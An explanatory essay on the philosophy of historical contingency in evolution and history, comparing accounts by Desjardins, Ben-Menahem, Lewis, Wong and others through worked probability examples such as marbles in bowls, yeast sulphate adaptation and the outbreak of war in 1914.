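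The argument combines two claims. The first is that the initial split does not settle whether a new species has begun. The second, which is Desjardins's third condition, is that different events after the split would have changed the probability that a new species formed. The first could be true without the second. If an isolated population were bound to become a separate species whatever mutations arose and in whatever order, it would still become one only through later events, but the outcome would not be path dependent.

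Ereshefsky's evidence about mutations is more relevant. He cites Dolph Schluter's work on mutation-order speciation and argues that the sequence of random losses in genetic drift can also affect where an isolated population ends up. The citrate-feeding bacteria show why order matters, since the key mutation would probably have been lost if it had arisen in the original ancestor.

Ereshefsky uses the same evidence against the suggestion that a species could die out and later arise again. The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the example of a lizard, *Cnemidophorus tesselatus*, that arose when two other species interbred. Kitcher thought that if the first hybrids had been wiped out and the same two species had interbred again, the new lizards could belong to the same species as the old. Ereshefsky replies that two separate founding populations are unlikely to evolve the same defining characters,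 even if they start out identical. This makes Kitcher's case improbable but does not show that it is impossible.

### Where the branch probabilities come from

Wong counts at least three conditional probabilities that an investigator must determine before calling an outcome path dependent under Desjardins's conditions. Wong's own account requires only the overall probability of the outcome, so he thinks it may be easier to test.

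Some of these probabilities come from known mechanisms, such as the relative rates of two kinds of mutation. Wong mentions mutational spectra, which record how often each mutation arises from a given starting sequence. Desjardins notes that small populations produce beneficial mutations at a lower rate, which makes some complex adaptations less likely. Two species could therefore have the same tree of possibilities but different probabilities on its branches.

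Other probabilities come from counting replays, and weaker path dependence takes more replays to detect. Suppose researchers replay evolution from S1 and from S2 and compare how often each leads to S3. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would need roughly a hundred replays from each state in the weak tree, but fewer than ten in the strong one. An experiment with four or five replicates could easily miss weak path dependence.

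Counts of this kind apply to a particular strain in particular conditions. Desjardins has been working with researchers at the University of Münster on whether historical contingency prevents others from reproducing evolution experiments. The Rotman Institute of Philosophy's *Historical Contingency & Biological Entanglement* reports their conjecture that systematically varying the background conditions, instead of standardising them, might make the results apply more widely. That seems plausible, but the experiment would then measure an average over many starting points, which could hide large differences between them.

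A tree also requires a list of the possible branches. *How Future Depends on the Past and on Rare Events* explains historicity partly as change in the space of possibilities, in which case nobody could have listed all the branches at the start. Desmond, in *Symmetry breaking and the emergence of path-dependence*, argues that branching trees have serious limitations and proposes networks of causes as a more general framework. A network still needs probabilities to show how much an earlier event changed the chance of a later one.

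For most of the history of life, no such counts exist. Without a mechanism or a set of comparable cases, a probability assigned to the survival of *Pikaia*'s lineage expresses a degree of belief, not a chance. But the third condition requires only that two probabilities differ, and evidence can sometimes show that one is higher than the other even when neither is known precisely. The citrate replays provided such evidence about early and late ancestors, although the probability of citrate use evolving from the original ancestor remains unknown.

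## Degrees of contingency and the description of the outcome

Desjardins's account measures how much earlier events change the probability of an outcome. In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem instead asks how large a change in initial conditions the outcome would have survived. She proposes a scale from necessity to contingency, on which outcomes more sensitive to initial conditions are more contingent.

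*Replaying Evolution* (American Scientist, 2017) describes an event near the contingent end of the scale. In February 1933, Giuseppe Zangara fired at President-elect Franklin D. Roosevelt from 25 feet away and failed to kill him because the bench Zangara was standing on wobbled. He might well have succeeded on a steadier bench. But no change to the bench would have ended the Great Depression that spring, so the Depression's continuation was much closer to the necessary end.

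One way to make the scale exact is to let *d* be the size of the smallest change in earlier conditions that would have prevented the outcome. The larger *d* is, the more necessary the outcome. Suppose someone releases one marble 8 centimetres inside the lip of a bowl and another 1 centimetre inside it. Both settle at the bottom, but *d* is 8 centimetres for the first and 1 centimetre for the second. The same kind of outcome can therefore be more contingent in one case than in another.

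### Stability, causation and determinism

Ben-Menahem considers it a merit of her proposal that it separates causality from necessity and chance from contingency. The wobble caused Zangara's failure and explains it well, but that does not mean he was bound to fail. The Depression, at the other end of the scale, also had causes, so finding an event's causes does not show where on the scale it belongs.

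The scale also applies whether or not the world is deterministic. Like Gould's altered replay, it compares different starting states, so an outcome can be sensitive to them even if determinism is true. An outcome can also be stable despite real chance, just as the pressure in a tyre would hardly vary even if each air molecule moved partly at random.

People also associate contingency with free will, and *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* collects several examples. Ben-Menahem's proposal sets the problem of free will aside but still allows that human action makes a difference. Whether or not Zangara was free to stay at home, we can ask what would have happened if he had stayed. Her proposal also allows for tendencies in history without implying that history has a goal, just as a marble tends towards the bottom of a bowl without aiming for it.

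Like causal dependence, sensitivity does not show how likely an outcome was. In an example from Wong, trains to Paris and Amsterdam leave from neighbouring platforms at St Pancras station in London, so a passenger's arrival in Paris is highly sensitive to where she walks. But she will almost certainly get there, because clear signs and announcements make mistakes rare. The exception is an outcome at the necessary end of the scale, which is certain because no possible change would prevent it.

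### Conditions, times and volumes

Kim Sterelny proposed a related measure, conditional inevitability. As Wong explains it, an outcome is conditionally inevitable when every course of events that passes through a certain condition leads to it. Conway Morris makes this kind of claim about humans when he argues that they were inevitable once life on Earth had begun, but he leaves open whether life was bound to begin. If life arose on only one suitable planet in a thousand and always led to something like humans, such creatures would be conditionally inevitable but very rare.

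The geographer Rob Inkpen and Derek Turner, who criticized Beatty's word "unpredictability", hold that the degree of contingency can change over time. In the example of the clashing mutations, a short delay could change the outcome at first, but once X2 has spread, only something much larger, such as a new environment, could change it. Contingency can also increase. A dynasty's survival may be secure while the king has three healthy sons, but a generation later it may depend on whether one child recovers from a fever.

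Biologists treat convergence, the independent origin of similar forms, as evidence against contingency. In *The Domain Relativity of Evolutionary Contingency*, Lewis (2018) begins by arguing that, on the best available accounts, any degree of one is compatible with any degree of the other. A coin toss illustrates the problem. A tiny change in the toss can turn heads into tails, so each result is highly sensitive to initial conditions. Yet heads will come up about fifty times in a hundred tosses because there are only two possible results.

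The number of possible outcomes makes a large difference to how often they repeat. If four lineages each evolve one of five equally likely designs, the probability that at least two of them share a design is

1 − (5 × 4 × 3 × 2) / 5⁴ ≈ 0.81.

With a thousand equally likely designs, it is about 0.006. Lewis therefore includes the size of the space of possible outcomes in the definition of contingency. In Wong's summary, contingency is strong when a small region of possible starting conditions leads to a large region of possible outcomes.

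This measure can rank cases differently from Ben-Menahem's. Suppose a marble lies in a tray with two pockets a centimetre apart, and a nudge of 1 millimetre at the start would have sent it into the other pocket. A second marble lies in a hollow at the top of a hill. It would have had to start 20 centimetres away to go over the edge, but it could then have rolled to any point around the foot of the hill. On Ben-Menahem's scale, the first marble's position is more contingent, because a smaller change would have altered it. On Lewis's, the second marble's position is more contingent if we consider all starting positions within 30 centimetres, because its possible resting places are spread over a far larger area.

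If we consider only starting positions within 10 centimetres, the second marble always stays in its hollow, and Lewis's ranking reverses. Lewis accepts this relativity, and holds that contingency has a degree only given a domain of possibilities and a way of measuring it. Ben-Menahem's scale also needs a measure, since without one we cannot tell whether a change is large or small. Changing a single letter of DNA, for example, is a tiny chemical change, but it may have a large effect on the body.

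| Account | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Menahem | How large a change the outcome would survive | How likely that change was, and how different the alternative would be |
| Sterelny | Whether a given condition guarantees the outcome | How likely the condition was |
| Inkpen and Turner | How the degree of contingency changes over time | How likely the outcome was at any given time |
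| Lewis | How widely outcomes spread from a given range of starting conditions | How likely each starting condition was |

### Whether science could have turned out differently

Ian Hacking, who coined the terms "contingentism" and "inevitabilism" for views about science, invited readers to rate themselves from one to five according to how central contingency was to their view. Martin objects that the participants in the debate disagree about different things, so a single number cannot represent their positions. Andrew Pickering thinks that physics could have been just as successful without quarks, for example if older cloud chambers had not given way to particle accelerators. James Cushing makes the narrower claim that physicists might have preferred David Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics to Niels Bohr's, which fits the same observations. Howard Sankey says that scientists might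 have collected other evidence or developed other instruments, but expects the effects of such accidents to disappear over time.

Martin uses Beatty's distinction to clarify the dispute. Both sides accept that science is contingent *upon* some of its history, but only contingentists hold that it is also contingent *per se*. Pickering's claim about quarks concerns contingency per se. Hacking presents the same view as a claim of dependence, in which scientists reach a theory by negotiating between earlier theories, the instruments, and theories about the instruments.

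The distinction helps, but how the outcome is described matters more. In one of Martin's examples, the Braggs, a family of physicists, might have taken up sheep shearing, which would probably have changed how scientists discovered the structure of DNA. An inevitabilist can agree that this might really have happened, and so accept both contingency per se and dependence when the outcome is the route to the discovery. But she denies that an equally successful science could have reached an incompatible conclusion about the structure itself.

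Martin then classifies contingentist views by which parts of science they hold to be contingent and what they take those parts to be contingent on. This counts against Hacking's single scale, but not against Ben-Menahem's idea of degrees. For a given result and the factors it might have depended on, we can still ask how large a change in those factors the result would have survived.

### One event under several descriptions

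The same problem arises outside science. Suppose that a lineage of light-sensitive animals can evolve an image-forming eye in any of five designs, that it can evolve only one of them, and that each has a probability of 0.19. Each design is contingent, since it fails to appear in about four replays out of five. But the probability that the lineage evolves an image-forming eye of some kind is

5 × 0.19 = 0.95.

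Nearly every replay would produce an eye, but two replays would produce the same design only about 18 per cent of the time (5 × 0.19²). The claims that the eye was almost bound to evolve and that it was a fluke could therefore both be true, if the first refers to any image-forming eye and the second to a particular design.

These numbers are made up, but experiments show the same pattern. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, reports an experiment in which eight populations of yeast evolved for about 200 generations with very little sulphate. Every population's fitness rose by at least 50 per cent. The researchers then sequenced two clones from each population and found changes involving *SUL1*, a gene for a protein that brings sulphate into the cell.

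| Description of the outcome | Clones that fit it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Some mutation involving *SUL1* | 16 |
| Extra copies of *SUL1* | 15 |
| Extra copies with the same breakpoints as in another clone | 0 |

Breakpoints are where the copied stretch of DNA begins and ends. The clones came in pairs from eight populations, so they are not sixteen independent replays, but the contrast between the rows is still striking. In their review of replay experiments, Blount and colleagues also find that repeatable outcomes are common, at least when researchers define them broadly, for example by gene instead of by mutation.

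Sensitivity also depends on how the outcome is described. If the bench had been steadier, Roosevelt might not have become president in March 1933, but a Democrat still would have, because the vice-president-elect, John Nance Garner, also a Democrat, would have taken office instead.

The outbreak of war in 1914 is a harder case. Suppose that from the start of 1911, each year that began without a general European war had a 25 per cent chance of bringing one. The probability that the war would begin in 1914 is then 0.75³ × 0.25, or about 0.11. The probability that it would begin by the end of 1920 is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.94. A war that began in 1914 *and* followed the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand would be less probable than either. Historians who call the war an accident often point to events in Sarajevo, where the archduke's driver took a wrong turn and stopped near the assassin.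 Those who call it inevitable usually have in mind the alliances and the arms race, which did not depend on the driver's route. Bakaiev, in a master's thesis on necessity in history, discusses the war in terms of degrees of overdetermination, where an event is overdetermined if it has more causes than it needed.

The constant 25 per cent is only an illustration, and a historian would have to defend a figure for each year. She would also have to decide whether a war in 1919, perhaps between different alliances, would count as the same outcome. If not, the broader description covers several different wars, just as "an image-forming eye" covers several designs.

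### Describing the starting point

The description of the starting point matters just as much. Suppose that one of the five designs is a camera eye, which has a single lens, and that some of the light-sensitive animals already make a clear protein suitable for a lens. A fifth of the lineages have the protein, and these evolve a camera eye with a probability of 0.75. The other four-fifths do so with a probability of 0.05. If the description of the starting point mentions only light-sensitive animals, the probability of a camera eye is

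0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.19.

For a lineage that has the protein, the camera eye therefore has a probability of 0.19 under one true description of the lineage's starting point and 0.75 under another. The probability under the coarser description depends on the proportion of lineages that have the protein. If half of them had it, that probability would be 0.4.

The same happens with the war. "Europe at the start of 1911" leaves open almost everything that diplomats and generals did over the next three years. "Europe on 31 July 1914" includes the Austrian attack on Serbia and the Russian mobilisation, so a general war in 1914 is far more probable given that description. Contingency seems to change over time partly because some possibilities really do disappear as events unfold, and partly because the starting point for the calculation changes.

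Martin distinguishes indeterminist contingency, where history itself involves randomness, from incompleteness contingency, where a certain set of causes does not determine the outcome, perhaps because the set leaves something out. Adding the missing cause to the description may remove incompleteness contingency, as adding the protein nearly does for the camera eye, but indeterminist contingency would remain however much we added about the starting point.

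### Whether contingency is only a matter of wording

Sceptics can use these examples to argue that contingency is not a feature of the world at all:

1. Every event fits many descriptions, some narrow and some broad.
2. How contingent the event is depends on which description we use.
3. Nothing about the event itself makes one of these descriptions the correct one.
4. So how contingent an event is depends on our choice of words.

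The premises are plausible, and the conclusion is true in the sense that no event has a degree of contingency until someone specifies the outcome and the starting point. But the answer need not be arbitrary once these are specified. A passenger walking along a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 205 relative to the track, and both figures are facts about her motion. Similarly, once we have fixed the descriptions and the range of cases to compare (Wong's modal range), how often the outcome occurs in that range is a fact about the world.

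The probabilities of the individual eye designs also determine the probability of an eye of some kind. If the five designs are mutually exclusive and each has a probability of 0.19, the total is 0.95. If each had a probability of only 0.06, the total would be 0.30, and raising it would require counting something other than these eyes. In the yeast experiment, the researchers chose to compare genes, but the result depended on how the populations adapted. If each population had adapted through a different gene, the first row of the table would have contained a much lower number.

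This reply defends specific claims about contingency but weakens general ones. Almost any outcome is certain under a broad enough description and a fluke under a narrow enough one, so saying that the history of life is contingent, or that it isn't, is not very informative. Lewis concludes that we should ask how contingent evolution is in a particular domain, as measured in a particular way. Wong (2019), in *The evolutionary contingency thesis and evolutionary idiosyncrasies*, similarly complains that many claims of contingency do not specify their scope or which biological forms they concern. For example, evidence that intelligence tends to evolve would bear on the question Gould left open about self-conscious intelligence in general, but would not refute his claim that *Homo sapiens* was a contingent detail.

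The reply also assumes that a fully specified question has a definite answer. This is easy to accept for yeast, since researchers can rerun the experiment, but much less clear for Europe in 1911, where almost all the cases in the range are histories that never happened.

### Choosing a description

The question being asked often determines which description to use. Nolan, in *The Possibilities of History*, observes that historians sometimes explain an event in contrast to others that might have happened. Explaining why war broke out in 1914 and not in 1912 requires the narrow description, and the wrong turn in Sarajevo may be part of the answer. The wrong turn may be irrelevant if the question is why Europe did not remain at peace, which requires the broader description.

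If the question does not name an alternative, it helps to ask what the outcome is supposed to explain. Suppose a biologist wants to know whether predators would have come to hunt by sight. Any of the five eye designs would do, so she should group them together. If she wants to know why human eyes have a blind spot, she needs to separate them. The blind spot results from the way nerve fibres leave the vertebrate retina, and an octopus has a camera eye without one. Bakaiev discusses a related idea, proportionality, as a tool for describing causes in history. Roughly, a proportional description of a cause includes what made a difference to the effect and omits the rest.

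Describing the starting point requires the same kind of judgement. Beatty's starting state leaves out which mutation arises first, because he was asking about selection alone. Someone who wanted to know whether mutation and selection together are enough to determine the outcome would have to include the order of the mutations. The two descriptions are equally accurate, but using the second to answer Beatty's question would hide the source of contingency he was looking for.

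Orgogozo asks what biologists mean by "same" when they study whether separate lineages evolve the same traits. Comparisons are fair only if they use one meaning throughout. A researcher who compared the fitness of bacteria in one experiment with the DNA of yeast in another would probably find the yeast's evolution more contingent, but the difference might come entirely from what she measured.

Researchers can also make a result look inevitable by choosing the description after they have seen it. Suppose the eight yeast populations had each adapted through a different gene. Someone could list the eight genes and truthfully say that every population had acquired a mutation in one of them, but this would give no reason to expect the same of a ninth population. By contrast, the claim that yeast short of sulphate tends to acquire mutations involving *SUL1* predicts something about the ninth population,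 and a further experiment could show it to be wrong.

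## Contingency as an objective probability within a stated range of cases

Researchers can test the claim about yeast and *SUL1* because it specifies both an outcome and the cases in which to look for it. Wong thinks every claim of contingency should specify both. On his account, an outcome O is contingent in a modal range R to the degree of its objective probability P, where P is neither 0 nor 1. The modal range is the set of cases considered, which can include possible as well as actual histories.

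The phrase "to the degree of" is easy to misread, because a higher P makes an outcome less contingent. An outcome is hardly contingent at a P of 0.9 and highly contingent at 0.1. In a 2019 paper, Wong had used a scale on which a higher probability means more contingency. It measures the contingency of a whole domain, such as the life of one continent, by the probability that the next form observed there evolved only once.

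An outcome is evitable if it fails to occur in at least one case in the range. Wong suggests 1 − P as a measure of how evitable it is. He requires evitability for contingency because an outcome can depend on earlier events and still have been bound to happen. A reviewer of the protein experiment by Xie and colleagues similarly argued that without some chance in the path to an outcome, there is no real contingency, "merely determinism".

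### Trajectory propensity and counterfactual robustness

An outcome can be probable because one course of events leading to it is very likely, or because many different courses would lead to it. Wong calls the probability of a particular course of events its trajectory propensity, without committing to any theory of what probabilities are. Counterfactual robustness is the degree to which the outcome would still occur if earlier conditions had been different.

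To show how the two combine, the table compares the two-well bowl with Beatty's single-well bowl. The right-handed person again releases the marble on the right 99 times in 100. Each figure is the probability that the marble ends up where a release on the right would take it.

| | Right-handed person | Person who tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| **One well** | 1 | 1 |
| **Two wells** | 0.99 | 0.5 |

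With one well, the result is completely robust, so it makes no difference who releases the marble. With two wells, the result depends on which side the marble is released from, but it is still almost certain because the right-handed person almost always releases it from the same side.

The same facts do not explain both features. Gravity and the shape of the bowl explain why a marble released on the right ends up on the right, but not why the person releases it there. Wong considers adding the person's handedness to the initial conditions. This would still leave the question of how likely the initial conditions were, because there would be a probability, also high, that the person is right-handed.

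Wong gives a possible biological counterpart. Recent studies suggest that formamide, a compound present in sizeable amounts on the early Earth, tends to produce the four bases of RNA. If so, histories in which life uses those four bases are more probable than histories in which it uses others. But this does not show how different life would have been with other bases. An account of contingency that considered only sensitivity to initial conditions would leave out the chemistry of formamide, even though that chemistry affects whether life could easily have been otherwise.

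### Calculating the probability of an outcome

Wong works through a chain in which A1 can lead to B1, and B1 can lead to O. A1 has a probability of 0.4. Once A1 has occurred, B1 has a probability of 0.3, and once B1 has occurred, O has a probability of 0.6. At the start, the probability of reaching O by this route is

0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.072.

The probability rises to 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18, once A1 has occurred, and to 0.6 once B1 has occurred as well. An outcome at the end of a long chain can be improbable even if every step is likely. Ten steps with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 0.35.

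The probabilities of other routes to O add to the total, as long as no history can belong to two routes. In Wong's example with three routes, the total is 0.14. The figures below for the second and third routes are made up to give the same total.

| First event | Probability of the first event | Probability of the second event after the first | Probability of O after both | Probability of the whole route |
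|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.072 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.040 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.028 |
| **Total** | 1.0 | | | 0.140 |

Each product in the last column is the trajectory propensity of one route. The number of rows reflects counterfactual robustness, since O can still occur if A1 does not. Wong mentions that more than one series of mutations can improve glucose transport in *E. coli*, so anyone who followed only one would underestimate the probability of improvement.

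### The modal range as a reference class

A reference class is the group of cases to which a probability refers. For example, a 40-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to both the class of smokers and the class of marathon runners, and the probability of dying within a year differs between the two classes. Similarly, a modal range is the group of cases to which a claim of contingency refers.

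In the example with three routes, P is 0.14 if R contains every history from the start. It is 0.18 if R contains only histories that begin with A1, 0.08 if they begin with A2, and 0.28 if they begin with A3. Widening R can lower or raise P. In the single chain, P falls from 0.6 to 0.072 as R is extended back in time, which fits Wong's claim that a wider range gives evolution more opportunity to leave the paths that lead to O. In the example with three routes, widening R from the histories that begin with A2 to all histories raises P from 0.08 to 0.14, because P for the wider range is a weighted average of its values for the narrower ones. The pattern Wong describes is common because people usually ask about outcomes that did occur, and the events before such an outcome tend to make it more likely.

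The citrate-feeding bacteria show how much the range matters. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, note that only one of the twelve populations had evolved the ability after 30 years. If R consists of populations founded from the same ancestor and kept in the same conditions for 30 years, the observed frequency is 1 in 12, or about 0.08. If R covers only the first 20,000 generations, the frequency is 0 in 12. Both figures are poor estimates of P because there are so few populations. For one success in twelve, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.38.

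The differences among the cases in a range also affect what P can reveal. According to Wong, P reflects only trajectory propensity if all the cases start identical. If some cases include an important early event and others do not, comparing the two groups shows whether the outcome is robust to the event's absence.

Some apparent disagreements about contingency come from considering different ranges of cases. Wong reports that the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij accepts contingency for early periods such as the Cambrian but denies it for later ones, when inherited patterns of development had limited what could evolve. Gould's view has a similar structure. He pointed out that crustaceans had repeatedly evolved the same kind of feeding appendage because they shared certain developmental precursors, but he thought those precursors could easily have been different. The appendages could therefore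 have a high P among animals with the precursors and a low P in a range that starts before the precursors evolved, so critics who cite such repeated evolution against Gould have not refuted him.

Wong leaves the choice of range to the investigator, who should match it to the question. A range limited to one small area and a short time may reveal little about evolution in general. A range that includes worlds with different laws of nature is almost impossible to study, because all our observations come from a world with one set of laws.

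In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is that a single event seems to have many different probabilities, depending on the class to which we assign it. Hájek answers that all probability is fundamentally conditional, so an event has no probability until we specify a condition. He concedes that the epistemological problem of which class to rely on remains. Wong's definition likewise removes the contradiction between two values of P for the same outcome, but someone who wants to know how contingent the rise of the mammals was still has to choose a range.

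### Five accounts and three requirements

Wong compares his proposal with four others on three requirements: an account should imply that contingent outcomes are not inevitable, allow contingency to vary in degree, and give history a role. For the third, he uses Richard Lewontin's term "historicities", meaning earlier events that might not have happened and on which later outcomes depended.

| Account | Implies evitability | Varies in degree | Gives history a role |
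|---|---|---|---|
| Causal dependence | No | No | Yes |
| Sensitivity to initial conditions | No | Yes | No |
| Desjardins's path dependence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contingency per se | Yes | Yes | No |
| Objective probability within a range | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Desjardins's account therefore does as well as Wong's. The two differ mainly in how history matters. Desjardins requires the outcome's conditional probability to depend on which earlier events occur, while Wong requires only that those events contribute to its total probability. Another difference is that Desjardins's conditions concern the process that leads to an outcome, while Wong's definition concerns only the outcome. Wong sees no good reason to prefer either approach and suggests there may be room for both.

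The entries in the last column are hard to defend. Wong rejects sensitivity to initial conditions because an outcome is just as sensitive whether those conditions were likely or unlikely. But causal dependence, which he accepts, also holds whether the earlier event was likely or unlikely. Neither account requires that the earlier event might not have happened, so both should fail under his own definition of historicities.

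Wong's own account meets this requirement too easily. A fair coin has a P of 0.5 and so counts as contingent, even though nothing before the toss made heads more or less likely. Wong answers that earlier events still contribute to an outcome's total probability. In his path-independent tree, the route through S1 contributes 0.4 to the probability of S3 and the route through S2 contributes 0.1, but these contributions differ only because S1 is more common. Any outcome that is contingent per se also has such contributions if it has a probability, yet Wong enters "no" for the per se account. Desjardins's account does better here because it requires history to make a difference, which Wong's only allows.

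An investigator can repair this by varying the modal range, taking one range of histories that all pass through S1 and another that all pass through S2, and comparing the two values of P. If the values differ, the first step made a difference to the outcome, as Desjardins's third condition requires. Wong recommends this kind of comparison to find out whether a historical event mattered. Establishing a role for history therefore requires at least two values of P, although Wong's definition requires only one.

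### What the account takes for granted

Wong assumes that the probabilities exist. He says he must "black-box" the issue of determinism and does not need to choose between interpretations of probability. This assumption does little harm when researchers can replay evolution many times or measure how often each mutation arises, but it matters more when the range contains few actual cases.

On a frequency interpretation, P is the proportion of cases in the range R in which the outcome occurs. If R contains only the actual history of life on Earth, vertebrates evolved in one case out of one, so P is 1 and their evolution was not contingent. To get a lower P, we have to add histories that never happened, and nobody can observe how often vertebrates evolve in those.

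A list of the possible histories does not determine P either. The range also needs weights that show how probable each case is, and those weights are themselves objective probabilities. In the two-well bowl, the marble can be released on either of two sides, one of which leads to the right-hand well. Counting each side once gives a P of 0.5, but the correct figure for the right-handed person is 0.99.

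Wong recognises part of this difficulty. Nobody can count possible worlds, he notes, because there are infinitely many, so he proposes using a probability measure instead. He also suggests imagining an infinite collection of copies of the system, each in some state, and asking how likely we would be to pick one in a given state at random. But "at random" is undefined until we know how the copies are distributed among the states. If there are objective probabilities, we can use Wong's account to understand what a claim of contingency means, and known mutation rates can sometimes supply the weights. But the account contains no independent reason to believe that such probabilities exist for the history of life as a whole.

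### Improbable outcomes

On this account, very improbable outcomes are highly contingent, which often seems right. For example, the probability of being dealt any particular hand of thirteen cards is about 1 in 635 billion, and the hand could very easily have been different.

Measuring an outcome's contingency by its improbability seems wrong for outcomes that are nearly impossible. Suppose that zebras had a minute but nonzero probability of evolving machine guns. This would count as one of the most contingent outcomes in biology, although most people would call it absurdly unlikely. If the probability fell to exactly 0, the outcome would not be contingent at all. The absence of machine guns would have a probability of almost 1 and would hardly be contingent, even though their presence and absence are two answers to the same question.

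The best remedy is to apply the measure only to outcomes that have occurred. Wong starts from a similar idea, that a contingent event "occurs in the actual world" but fails to occur in at least one possible world, but his formal definition omits the first condition. If that condition is restored, 1 − P measures how easily something that happened could have failed to happen, and the measure no longer applies to the zebras' machine guns.

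*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* notes that "contingency" can mean an unlikely event, as in planning for every contingency, or an event that depends on another and is quite likely once the other has happened. Wong's measure suits only the first meaning. Suppose that an earlier mutation has a probability of 0.95, and that a later mutation spreads with a probability of 0.9 if the earlier one is present and never spreads without it. The later mutation then spreads with a probability of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. On Wong's scale it is only slightly contingent, although it depends entirely on the earlier one. To convey that dependence, a biologist would have to report the probabilities with and without the earlier mutation, 0.9 and 0, as well as the overall probability.

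## Where contingency comes from

Wong's definition assigns an outcome a probability but does not require an explanation of what made the outcome uncertain, and neither do the accounts by Beatty, Desjardins and Ben-Menahem. McConwell and Currie call such accounts source-independent, because they specify only a pattern, such as one starting point with several possible outcomes. A source-dependent account also specifies the process that produces the pattern. For example, "Citrate use in *E. coli* was path dependent" is a source-independent claim, while "Citrate use depended on which mutations had already spread when the key one arose" is source-dependent.

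These are two ways of describing contingency rather than two kinds of it, and they differ in degree. Powell and Mariscal, for example, require a contingent outcome to depend on low-probability events, which narrows the possible sources without specifying one.

### Natural selection as a source

McConwell and Currie think the source matters because Gould used contingency in an argument about the limits of natural selection. Biologists call change within populations microevolution. They call the large-scale history of species and larger groups, including mass extinctions, macroevolution. Gould did not think the theory of natural selection was wrong, but he doubted that selection within populations could account for the main patterns of macroevolution. His argument has roughly this form:

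1. Macroevolution is contingent.
2. If macroevolution is contingent, selection within populations is not enough to explain it.
3. So selection within populations is not enough to explain it.

McConwell and Currie reply that the second step needs more support, because natural selection can itself produce contingency. Three-colour vision could spread among fruit-eating primates only if offspring inherited it, so its spread depended on an earlier condition. But inheritance is part of natural selection, so a biologist who mentions it has not gone beyond the theory. They add that the order of events matters, since three-colour vision is an adaptation for finding fruit only if it spread after the animals had begun to eat fruit. This example is less convincing, because the order affects why primates have three-colour vision but not necessarily whether they have it.

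A made-up case shows more clearly how selection can make an outcome depend on the past. Suppose a species of poisonous butterfly has two colour patterns, red and yellow, and birds learn to avoid whichever they meet more often. Each pattern's fitness is 1 plus a tenth of its share of the population. If 60 per cent of the butterflies are red and 40 per cent are yellow, red has a fitness of 1.06 and yellow 1.04, so red spreads and eventually takes over. If the starting shares are reversed, yellow takes over. As in the two-well bowl, the outcome depends on the starting point, and selection completely explains the result.

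McConwell and Currie also say that selection can make outcomes unpredictable. This holds only if the starting state leaves out fitness and inheritance, and Beatty's starting state should include both.

The second step of Gould's argument therefore fails if "contingent" has the causal-dependence sense. In the unpredictability sense, the step is true almost by definition, because something besides selection must make the replays differ. Mutation and drift could do this, but they also operate within populations and belong to microevolutionary theory. To show that macroevolution needs its own theory, Gould had to identify a source of contingency that operates on whole species or larger groups.

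### Chance events

Orgogozo lists chance events at many stages of evolution, including copying errors in DNA, the cosmic rays that cause some mutations, and the shuffling of chromosomes into eggs and sperm. Genetic drift is another source of chance. Philosophers disagree about exactly what drift is, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016), they seem to agree that calling it "random" does not imply indeterminism.

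Drift can defeat selection even in a large population, because every new mutation starts with a single carrier. Suppose carriers leave 1.05 offspring on average while the rest of the population leaves 1, and that the number varies at random from one individual to the next. On the usual assumption about that variation (a Poisson distribution), the probability *x* that the mutation escapes early extinction satisfies

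1 − x = e^(−1.05x),

which gives an *x* of about 0.09. If many identical populations each received this beneficial mutation once, about ten in eleven would lose it.

Chance has even more influence when selection does not favour one variant over another. Wong writes in *This View of Contingent Life* that the palaeontologist G. G. Simpson found antelope horns of many shapes and sizes with no real difference in function. Simpson concluded that selection could not distinguish between equally good solutions to the same problem.

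A difference that hardly matters when it arises can also matter later. In mosquitoes, changing one amino acid in one protein from glycine to serine gives strong resistance to organophosphate insecticides. Orgogozo reports that this change occurred in five species but not in twelve others. DNA can spell glycine in several ways. The five species had a spelling one letter away from serine, while the other twelve had spellings two letters away. All the spellings produce the same protein, so drift may well have settled which one each species had, long before anyone sprayed insecticide. If so, the same ancestors could have ended up with either kind of spelling, and resistance later depended on which kind they had.

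### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. If a difference *d* doubles at each step, then after *n* steps it is

d × 2ⁿ.

Because the difference doubles at each step, it grows about a thousandfold in ten steps (2¹⁰ is 1,024) and about a millionfold in twenty. Someone who measures the starting state a thousand times more accurately can therefore forecast only ten steps further ahead.

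A simple population model behaves this way. In the model, *x* is an insect population's size as a share of the largest possible, and next year's share is always 4x(1 − x). A small population grows quickly, while a crowded one exhausts its food and crashes. The table shows two populations that start almost equal.

| Year | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.00% | 30.01% |
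| 5 | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| 12 | 55.4% | 14.7% |
| 14 | 4.6% | 100.0% |

In this model, the gap between two populations doubles each year on average, though not evenly. After ten years it is about 340 times its original size, and by the fourteenth year one population is near its minimum while the other is at its maximum.

Nothing in the model is random, so two populations that started at exactly 30 per cent would stay equal for ever. Chaos alone therefore produces an extreme form of causal dependence, not contingency in the unpredictability sense. Beatty paraphrases the meteorologist Edward Lorenz as saying that the present fixes the future, but an approximate present does not approximately fix it. Very different outcomes can follow from a starting point of "about 30 per cent", though this leaves open whether those outcomes have stable probabilities.

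If the world has real chance in it, chance events could create small differences that chaos would then enlarge. A difference of one part in a billion grows as large as the whole after about thirty doublings.

Gould remarked that altering an early event "ever so slightly" would send evolution down a different channel. Evolution could be this sensitive at some points without being chaotic. In a bowl with two wells, a tiny push changes where a marble settles only if the marble is released near the ridge between them. To show that evolution is chaotic, a biologist would have to show that small differences keep growing along most of its course, not just at a few turning points.

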